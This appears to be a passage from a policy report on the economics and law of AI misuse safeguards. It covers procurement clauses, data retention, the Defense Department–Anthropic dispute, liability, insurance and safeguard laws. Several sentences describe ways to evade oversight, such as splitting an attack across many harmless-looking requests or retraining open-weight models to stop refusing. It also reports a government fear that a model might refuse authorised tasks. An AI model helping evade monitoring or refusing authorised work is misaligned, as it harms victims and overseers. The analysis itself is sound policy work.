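Governments could demand more, because one standard clause can bind many suppliers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, drafted a clause for AI contracts. Part of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have removed suppliers' usage limits. The draft included a licence to use the supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose", as quoted in ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), from an advocacy group that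 opposed the draft. The clause would also have overridden the supplier's terms of service, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026).

The GSA's June revision pulled back from that licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) says the new requirements cover data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development. Only the last seems likely to concern what a supplier's other customers do. The clause was still a proposal in August, when contractors responded to it in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

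Large customers can also get a safeguard loosened. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the CDC's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. This was probably a sensible exception, since a public health agency may well need answers about disease that a provider would not give to a stranger, but a student with the same question would have had no way to negotiate one.

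### Customers who want no records kept

Many businesses do not want a provider to keep their requests, which may contain trade secrets or patients' details. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered approved business customers "zero data retention". Under this arrangement, the provider generally deletes requests and answers as soon as it has processed them, so a later leak cannot expose the deleted text.

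Deleting requests also removes the evidence that monitoring depends on. A filter can still check each request as it arrives, but a user might ask for the parts of an attack in 20 requests over a week, each of which may look harmless. A provider can connect those requests if it keeps them for 30 days, but not if it deletes them immediately. If it deletes them and later bans the account, it also cannot check what else the user did.

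National security customers demand more. The department used Claude Gov, a version of the model for such customers that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and the scoring system cannot block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore called the department's usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Apart from training the model, Anthropic had to rely on the department to follow the policy.

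Most businesses that ask for deletion are probably protecting secrets, not planning attacks. The greater danger is someone else using the account, such as a thief with a stolen API key or one of the thousands of users of a product built on the model. Providers can reduce this danger by offering deletion only to customers they have checked, by keeping risk scores after deleting the text, or by requiring customers to review their own records. Each condition inconveniences the customer, and a competitor may offer the same privacy without it.

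### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every limit and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

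On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts. Carahsoft's *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a reseller's guide, gives the deadline as 180 days. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers and that none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 27 February, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might instead use emergency production powers to force it to supply Claude without its limits on use.

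Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. In a leaked internal message, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the protections in that deal as "safety theater", but as a competitor he was not a neutral judge.

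The government's main argument was that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should set the terms of war. AFPI, a policy group that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals case, objected to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The department also argued that it could not trust the product. In a memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later said that Anthropic had wanted officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

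Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law was not written with AI's capabilities in mind. It said in March that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that it wanted no part in operational decisions. It had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. On sabotage, it presented evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model the department had deployed, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

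Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour. It found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticising it, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond what the law allowed. The court noted that Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" on 4 March, a day after the formal designation. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

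The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the parallel designation. At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority held the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised tasks. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work.

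On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

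Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the department would not have to accept its limits. The California court said that the department was free to choose its supplier, so a customer that wants fewer limits can buy from a company that sets fewer. Anthropic lost some business by keeping its two limits. More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that the full set of restrictions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

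The department was asking for freedom in its own use of Claude, not for weaker filters for other users, so the dispute did little direct damage to the safeguards that protect the public from criminals. Its indirect effect may be larger, because other providers have now seen what can happen to a company that refuses a powerful customer. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* describes a presidential directive for national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the directive's policies.

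### Cheap models and spillovers

The heavy use of Chinese models on OpenRouter suggests that safety warnings have not kept customers away from cheap models. But OpenRouter is a single marketplace, and its figures do not separate large companies from hobbyists, so they cannot show how many big businesses have switched to cheap models.

A firm that chooses an open-weight model must pay for any further safety work itself. In Tsoy's model, this generally leaves its product less safe than one built on a provider's model, because no provider is spreading the cost over many buyers. The firm will still try to stop its chatbot from embarrassing it. If only its own staff use the model, the switch creates little danger of misuse, but it deprives a more careful provider of revenue it could have spent on safeguards.

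When businesses do pay for safeguards, other people may benefit, because refusal training is part of the model and all customers who use the same version get it. Suppose banks pay for a model that their customers cannot trick into writing abuse under a bank's name. Tricks that get round a model's refusals often work for more than one purpose, so training the model to resist them may also stop someone who wants help with a scam.

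Filters and monitoring spread less easily, because a provider can set them differently for each customer, as Anthropic did for the department. A bank can have a strict filter on its chatbot while the provider runs a loose one for everybody else. Extending the strict filter to everyone would cost little, since the bank's fees have already paid for its design and an efficient filter needs little computing. The provider may still decide against it, because its other customers would get more refusals and no benefit they would pay for.

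## Liability and insurance

Liability gives providers a reason to maintain safeguards even if customers don't know or care about them, because it makes providers pay for the harm. Victims can sue without having bought anything from the providers or had any say in their filters.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose a safeguard lowers the yearly chance of a serious attack through a provider's model from *p*₀ to *p*₁. The attack would do harm *H*, and *s* is the chance that the victims win in court and collect the full amount. The safeguard is worth buying if

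(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *s* × *H* > *C* + *L* − *B*,

where *C* is its cost, *L* is the profit lost to false refusals and identity checks, and *B* is what buyers will pay extra for it. The left side is the damages the provider can expect to avoid.

For example, a filter and the staff to run it lower the chance of a $200 million attack from 4% to 1% a year, which prevents $6 million of harm in an average year. They cost $1 million, false refusals lose the provider another $500,000, and buyers pay $300,000 extra. The net cost is therefore $1.2 million. (All these figures are invented.)

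| Chance that victims win and collect | Damages avoided per year | Provider's gain from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.3 million | −$0.9 million |
| 20% | $1.2 million | 0 |
| 50% | $3.0 million | $1.8 million |
| 100% | $6.0 million | $4.8 million |

The provider will keep the safeguard only if it expects more than one claim in five to succeed. If victims have a 50% chance of tracing the attack to the provider, a 50% chance of persuading a court that it is responsible and a 60% chance of collecting the money, only 15% of claims succeed and the provider drops the safeguard. For a filter with a net cost of only $120,000, a 2% chance of a claim succeeding would be enough for the provider to keep it.

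Courts could in theory compensate for failed claims by raising the damages in successful ones. The usual formula, discussed in *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026), divides the harm by the chance of having to pay, so a provider with a 10% chance of paying for a $200 million harm would owe $2 billion when a claim succeeded. American courts mostly reserve such punitive awards for malicious or reckless conduct, and many providers could not pay one.

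In a price war, liability gives providers a more durable reason to maintain safeguards than reputation does. When markups shrink, a provider loses less from each customer who leaves, but it owes victims of misuse as much as before. Low markups weaken liability only when they leave the provider unable to pay damages.

### Liability in laboratory markets

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's laboratory experiment is the main test of liability in markets where buyers cannot judge quality. Each buyer has either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability. The cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A buyer gets 10 if the treatment works and nothing if it fails, or 1.6 for not buying.

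Without rules, buyers expect a selfish seller to provide the cheap treatment and charge the higher of its two prices. In theory, competition therefore pushes that price down to 3, and half the buyers leave with their problem unsolved. Under liability, the seller has to fix the problem. The predicted price rises to 5, but buyers and sellers together earn twice as much.

The participants behaved better than this theory predicts, but liability still made the biggest difference. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before had little effect. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it made the market more efficient only when sellers were also liable.

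In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), AI models played the same game once, as both buyers and sellers. Without liability, no deals succeeded, because the sellers set aggressive prices and the buyers did not trust them. Human markets without liability did much better, since some sellers were honest and buyers were willing to risk buying from them. Liability improved the human markets too, but letting buyers verify the treatment they received did not.

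In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents play 16 rounds of a market game. Prices fell until most buyers took part, but sellers kept cheating unless instructed to care about others. Buyers focused on low prices and ignored what the markups revealed about sellers' incentives. People who choose an AI model by its price per token may be making a similar mistake.

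In all these experiments, the buyer is the victim and knows when a treatment has failed. The liability rule is also perfectly enforced, because a liable seller cannot leave a big problem unsolved. The results are therefore most relevant to the bottom row of the table, where every claim succeeds.

### Tracing the harm

Victims of AI misuse often start with little information. When a hacker locks a company's files, the company may not know that the hacker used AI, and malicious code usually carries no sign of which model wrote it. If the hacker used three models, each provider can argue that the other two models caused the damage.

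The best evidence is usually in the provider's own records, which may not exist if a business customer has arranged for immediate deletion. Liability could encourage providers to keep fewer records, since courts punish companies for destroying evidence once they expect a lawsuit but rarely for failing to collect it.

It is sometimes easier to tell which model an attacker used. Grok posted its images in public, and police who arrest a fraudster may find his conversations with a model on his laptop. The dispute may then be about who in the model's supply chain is responsible. A model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would allow joint and several liability among the companies in that chain, under which a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them. The developer would not be liable as the model's manufacturer if someone else had substantially altered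 the model. For example, if a host retrained an open-weight model until it stopped refusing harmful requests, the victim might be able to sue only the host.

### When the user commits a crime

Courts are often reluctant to blame a seller for a crime its customer chose to commit. But American negligence law makes an exception when the risk of that crime is the reason the defendant should have been careful. A hotel that leaves its master keys lying around cannot avoid a guest's claim by blaming the burglar. Inadequate misuse safeguards seem to fall under this exception, since such safeguards exist to stop crimes by customers. It is less clear whether an AI provider owes strangers the care a hotel owes its guests.

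In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that social networks had not aided a terrorist attack merely because terrorists used their services and the companies did too little to remove them. The case concerned aiding and abetting, which is harder to prove than negligence. Social networks also pass on what their users write, whereas an AI model generates the answer itself. For the same reason, the law that protects American websites from liability for users' posts may not protect AI providers.

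In the best-known early lawsuits against AI companies, the user was the victim. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI over her son's suicide and treated the chatbot app as a product. Two later cases involve harm to someone else:

- In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. It alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions about her.
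- In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI over sexualised images of her that users had made with Grok.

St. Clair's case is closer to ordinary misuse than Adams's, because the users got what they asked for and a filter could have stopped them, whereas Adams's son was not using ChatGPT as a tool to commit the crime. No court appears to have issued a final judgment ordering a provider to compensate a third party for a customer's misuse, so providers can only guess at *s*. The guess may still be large enough to matter to xAI, whose owner, SpaceX, has set money aside partly for possible court losses over Grok.

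Cheap safeguards should make it easier to win such cases. Under a well-known test in American law, a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The filter in the example costs $1.5 million, including lost sales, and prevents $6 million of harm, so a provider without it would be negligent under this test. Victims could also point to filters that other companies already use at little cost.

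### Proposals in the United States

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, according to the California State Senate. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would create such liability.

The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes wording that would make developers liable when a lack of reasonable care is a "proximate cause" of the harm, meaning a cause close enough to count legally. A provider could still argue that the user's crime was the real cause. According to the copy of the bill on congress.wiki, for most claims of bad design the victim would also have to prove that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

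After AI agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026, senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

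The draft SAFE AI Act goes further than most in regulating developers, but its liability terms may do little about misuse. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a company asks an agent to test the company's network and the agent breaks into a hospital's instead, the developer would probably have to pay. If a criminal orders the agent to attack the hospital and it obeys, the developer's liability could depend on whose intention counts, since the criminal intended the attack but the developer did not. If the model only writes the malicious code and the criminal runs it, it is harder to say that the model acted against the hospital at all.

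The draft has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It would leave states free to adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A state could therefore make developers liable for misuse even if Congress did not.

### The European Union's new rules

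The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims must show that the product was defective and harmed them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence about a product, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that it was defective. This could help victims who need a provider's records.

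The directive also says that a maker's liability does not shrink because someone else, such as a criminal user, contributed to the harm. The victim must still show a defect, which depends on the safety people are entitled to expect when others use the product in foreseeable ways. The directive's preamble counts some misuse as foreseeable use, giving the example of a machine operator who loses concentration. Crime is foreseeable too, but a court may well decide that a model is not defective merely because a determined criminal got past its refusals.

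Another obstacle is that the directive covers only some kinds of harm. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost data, with exclusions for property and data used for work. A hospital could not recover the cost of a cyberattack, although a patient injured as a result might have a claim. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam would get nothing under the directive, because her loss is purely financial.

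The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over careless conduct under national law, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the case for trying again.

### Providers that cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed why liability has less effect on a company with few assets. A company with $5 million can lose no more than that, so a $500 million accident costs it the same as a $5 million one. It will take too little care and may enter a dangerous business that it would avoid if it had to pay for all the harm it caused.

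Under strict liability, a provider pays for the harm however careful it was, so adequate safeguards remove only part of its liability. Under negligence, it pays only if it was careless, so adequate safeguards remove all of it. The table applies both rules to the earlier example and assumes that the $1.2 million safeguard counts as reasonable care.

| Provider's assets | Chance of a successful claim needed under strict liability | Chance needed under negligence |
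|---|---|---|
| $200 million or more | 20% | 15% |
| $50 million | 80% | 60% |
| $5 million | Certainty is not enough | Certainty is not enough |

Despite its lower thresholds, negligence is not always the better rule, because victims would have to prove carelessness and would therefore win less often. Neither rule would change the smallest provider's behavior. Small hosts of open-weight models are often in this position, and they also face the most pressure to cut prices.

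Companies can limit what they pay in damages by holding few assets. In a 1990 study, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that after American courts expanded liability for long-term hazards, the number of small firms grew faster in dangerous industries, apparently because large firms were moving risky work into small firms to avoid liability. An AI company could likewise sell its riskiest service through a small subsidiary.

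Another of the Future of Life Institute's model bills would impose strict liability on leading developers for catastrophic harm and rule out the defence that a model acted autonomously. According to the institute's summary, it would also void contracts that make other companies cover the developer's losses, and would allow class actions. The bill would make claims more likely to succeed, but even the largest developer could not pay for a pandemic, so for the worst disasters the developer's wealth limits how much liability can deter.

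### Providers beyond the courts

Collecting damages can be difficult even when the provider has money. A victim in Texas can sue a Chinese company in an American court, for example, but the company may have no American assets to seize. The EU directive partly deals with this by letting victims claim from whoever imported a foreign product, but there may be no importer when a customer uses a foreign model through an API.

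Many unofficial resellers are anonymous, and a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own computer has no provider. The victim could try to sue the model's developer instead. The EU directive's exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity may cover some open-weight models. Developers elsewhere can point out that they lost control of the model when they published it.

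Liability could put the most careful providers at a price disadvantage. A provider that courts can reach has to pay for safeguards and expected damages, while a host beyond their reach pays for neither. Some price-sensitive customers would move to that host. Large businesses would be slower to follow, since their lawyers would ask who pays if something goes wrong.

### More false refusals

A liable provider may also become too cautious, because it pays for the harm from attacks that get through but bears little of the harm from refusing legitimate requests.

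Suppose a stricter filter would prevent $100,000 of harm a year, and half the claims for that harm would have succeeded, so the provider saves $50,000 in damages. The filter also blocks 100 security teams, each of which loses $2,000 of work, but the provider loses only $20,000 in sales. The provider gains $30,000 by tightening the filter, while society loses $100,000, because the $200,000 of lost work exceeds the harm prevented. Without liability, the provider would leave the filter loose, which would be better for society.

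Liability creates a similar problem in medicine. In 1996 Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly Americans with heart disease and found that hospital spending was 5 to 9% lower in states that had directly limited malpractice claims, with no substantial difference in deaths or complications. Some of the extra treatment in other states apparently protected doctors more than patients. Unlike patients in an emergency, AI customers can switch providers if theirs refuses too many requests.

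The Institute for Law & AI, writing about an earlier California bill, responds to the worry that strict liability would stifle innovation by arguing that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This is a good argument if developers also collect most of the benefits, but they don't when a model helps a security team protect a hospital that never pays the provider. Full liability for every harm could therefore drive out some useful services. A clear negligence standard would reduce this problem, because a provider that met it could answer the security team without fear of being sued.

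### What insurers cover

Insurance can preserve or remove the incentive that liability creates. In the example, if half of all claims succeed, a provider without the safeguard can expect to pay $4 million a year in damages, and a provider with it $1 million. An insurer that can check the safeguard might set its premiums close to those amounts, so the provider would save about $3 million in premiums by spending $1.2 million on the safeguard. If the insurer cannot check and charges everyone $4 million, the provider has no reason to buy the safeguard.

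Many insurers have responded to AI by excluding it from their coverage. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley has a broader, absolute exclusion. These clauses remove coverage for defamatory answers and bad advice as well as for a customer's crime.

Insurers worry partly because AI losses may arrive all at once. A flaw in one popular model could lead to claims from thousands of companies in the same week, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. Using several models may not spread the risk much. Bauer cites a study of more than 350 models in which the more accurate ones tended to make the same mistakes.

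Exclusions leave providers to pay from their own assets, which makes more of them judgment-proof. Bauer's model of professional services such as legal advice gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. It covers six kinds of work in four legal systems. The seller's assets were the tightest limit on what it could credibly promise to pay in 3 of the 24 combinations when insurance covered AI, and in 11 under the new exclusions. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, set the model's inputs by judgment rather than estimating them. In his cases, the victim is the buyer.

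The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, which would pay for losses from the attack in the example but not from a much larger one. Specialist insurers have begun to require evidence. Armilla, which sells policies backed by Lloyd's of London, assesses a model before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its cover to its own standard, which includes safeguards against using the product for cyberattacks.

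AI insurance policies are mainly for businesses that use AI or build products on it, and they mostly cover mistakes. No insurer appears to publish premiums that fall as a provider's misuse safeguards improve. Because there have been few court judgments, an insurer would have little basis for setting such a discount.

Cyber insurance shows how this could change. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many insurers stopped covering companies that let staff log in with only a password. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of an electronics manufacturer that had overstated its login protections and then suffered a ransomware attack, and the manufacturer agreed to the cancellation. An AI insurer could similarly void a policy if the provider switched off its filter. The insurer would have more reason than most customers to check, because it would have to cover the losses from an attack.

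A judgment-proof provider, one with too few assets to pay damages, does not fear lawsuits and will not buy liability insurance unless the law requires it. Judson Boomhower found in a 2019 study that when Texas tightened its requirement that oil and gas producers carry financial guarantees, small producers caused less environmental damage and produced less, while most large producers were unaffected. A similar rule for AI might push out providers that survive by ignoring risk, along with some careful ones that could not afford the premium.

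## Legal minimum safeguards and the providers they miss

Liability makes a provider pay after an attack, but only if the victims can trace the attack to the provider and the provider has the money. A safeguard floor is a legal minimum level of safeguards that every covered provider must have in place beforehand. It can work even on a company too poor to pay damages, because a regulator can act before anyone is hurt.

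### How a floor changes competition

With a legal minimum, a careful provider no longer loses customers to a careless one, because both must pay for the required safeguards and, as in the earlier two-firm example, pass the cost on to buyers. A price war can still reduce their profits, but no provider can win it by dropping a required safeguard.

This is one reason some firms ask for rules. A law with inspections would also give each firm some assurance that its rivals had not secretly loosened their filters. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's main AI safety law, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. But the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology firms, opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

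A more cynical explanation is that rules with high fixed costs, such as audits and paperwork, shut out small rivals. A large company may gain more from a small host's closure than it pays for its own audit. Something similar happened when the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites soon used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Fixed costs may not explain the whole effect, because websites may also have trusted the big suppliers more to obey the law.

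Legislators often exempt small companies, as California did in SB 53. The exemption makes it hard to argue that the law was designed to shut out small rivals, but it also lets exempt companies undercut covered ones on price. A law could avoid some of this conflict by requiring every provider to run a basic filter, which costs little, and requiring only large providers to pay for audits.

### Four kinds of duty

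Suppose a provider employs 40 people to review suspicious accounts and wants to dismiss 20 of them to lower its price. Whether the law prevents this depends on the kind of duty it places on the provider.

If the provider only has to disclose its safeguards, it can dismiss the 20 reviewers and, at most, will have to report that it did. If it has to follow its own published plan, it can dismiss them unless the plan promises 40 reviewers, and even then it may be able to rewrite the plan. An honest auditor makes it harder to break the plan in secret, but a company that promises little will pass easily. Only a duty to reach a set level of protection stops the provider from cutting below it, though the provider could still dismiss reviewers if better software made up for them.

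### American state laws

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Mayer Brown (2025), it covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts heavier duties on those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding those duties by training its models through a small subsidiary.

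SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework for handling catastrophic risk (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). It does not say how good the safeguards must be. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The law makes secret cuts riskier. A developer that states in its framework that a filter checks every answer, but checks only one in ten, is breaking the law. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), a developer that violates its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and companies are barred from retaliating against employees who report violations. That protection may matter more than the penalty, since the public learned of OpenAI's shortened testing from insiders. A developer that saved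 $5 million in a year by violating its framework would be $4 million ahead after one maximum penalty, although the state could allege several violations.

SB 53 also covers only catastrophes. It defines these as incidents of certain kinds, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A developer could therefore dismiss everyone who investigates ordinary fraud without breaking this law.

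New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which came closer to setting a real minimum safeguard. The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow their own frameworks, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The amendment published by the New York State Senate repealed and replaced the original article.

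Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a developer now risks $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million after that. New York requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

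Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. The audits should make it harder for developers to hide broken promises, but will do less to stop them from making weaker ones.

### The European Union and China

The EU AI Act requires more than a plan. Since August 2025, developers of new models that pose "systemic risk" have had to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

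The Act does not specify how far a developer must reduce the risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds some detail. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise safeguards that can withstand attempts to get round them, and the code gives filters, refusal training and staged access as examples. Each developer proposes an acceptable level of risk, which the Commission can challenge. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

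A developer that loosened its biological weapons filter to save money would therefore have to defend the change to a regulator, even if it had rewritten its own plan first. It could probably cut its fraud team without having to justify the decision, because the code focuses on severe risks such as weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

China regulates the service as well as the model. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China, including those that run someone else's model. A provider that finds a customer using its service to break the law must warn, restrict or cut off the customer, keep records and report the case. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. Under the technical standard for this assessment, a model should refuse at least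 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of acceptable ones.

These percentages come closer to a measurable minimum safeguard than anything in the American laws or the EU Act. But the forbidden questions mostly concern political content, extremism, obscenity and discrimination, so a model could pass and still help a hacker. The Measures also exempt services that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a Chinese provider that must follow these strict rules at home can sell abroad without following them.

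| Law | In force | Whom it covers | Main duties | Would it stop a provider from cutting safeguards to lower its price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Disclose; follow own plan | Only if the cut breaks the published plan |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Same thresholds | Disclose; follow own plan | Only if the cut breaks the published plan |
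| Illinois SB 315 | 2027, with audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Similar, plus annual audits | As above, but secret cuts are harder to hide |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | Developers above 10^25 operations | Disclose; reduce systemic risks | Probably, for severe risks |
| China's Interim Measures | August 2023 | Public services in China | Pass tests; act against illegal use | Yes, for the content tested |

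### Who falls outside the rules

In California, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million has only the lighter duties, and a developer whose models stay below that threshold has none. By a common rule of thumb, DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. Newer models may have used more. *Beyond Training* lists several ways to build a capable model below such limits, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more computation for each answer.

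California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, a state department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

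Hosts fall outside these rules for a different reason, which is that the American and EU thresholds apply to whoever trained the model. *Beyond Training* notes that the EU threshold does not address what happens when the model answers requests. A host that adds no filter and checks no accounts breaks none of these rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes responsible for it if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, but retraining a model to stop refusing requests takes far less than that.

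The developer's terms of use rarely fill this gap. Chae and colleagues found that 61% of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models had permissive licences, which grant such broad rights that a developer can hardly forbid particular uses. Even a developer with an enforceable ban often cannot see what a host's customers do with the model.

Official resellers of closed models depend on a covered developer, which can require safeguards by contract. Unofficial resellers have no such contract and often no known address. The RAISE Act covers models that operate even partly in New York, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and the EU AI Act applies to foreign developers that sell in Europe. But fines are harder to collect from a foreign developer with no local staff or assets. When someone runs an open-weight model privately, there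 is no provider to regulate, so the law can act only on the developer before it releases the model.

Legislators could extend the rules to hosts. *Beyond Training* examined 20 ways to govern a model while it is in use and judged that the basic technology for 15 of them was already in commercial use, though it might not stop a determined opponent. It also discussed making cloud companies identify their customers, as banks do. That requirement could reach small hosts that rent their machines from a few large companies.

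### When a weak rule lowers safety

Regulating only the companies that run or adapt a model could backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that does some safety work on an AI model and a second firm that adds more for its own product. The product's revenue rises with its total safety, and the two firms split that revenue in proportions they agree on beforehand.

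In a simple case, the developer does an amount *x* of safety work at a cost of *x*², and the firm adds *y* at a cost of *y*². They split the revenue, *x* + *y*, equally. Without a law, each stops at 0.25, because further work would cost it more than its half of the added revenue. The product's safety is therefore 0.50. The table applies Laufer and colleagues' formulas to three possible laws.

| Legal minimum | Developer's work | Firm's work | Total safety | Developer's profit | Firm's profit |
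|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40, on the firm only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60, on the firm only | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 on the developer and 1.00 on the firm | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the law requires the firm to meet a minimum safety level of 0.40, the developer can stop working on safety, because the firm must then reach 0.40 by itself. The developer saves about 0.06 in costs and loses 0.05 in revenue, and the product ends up less safe than the 0.50 it would reach without a law. Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak minimum has this effect however the developer and the firm split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A minimum of 0.50 or higher cannot lower safety.

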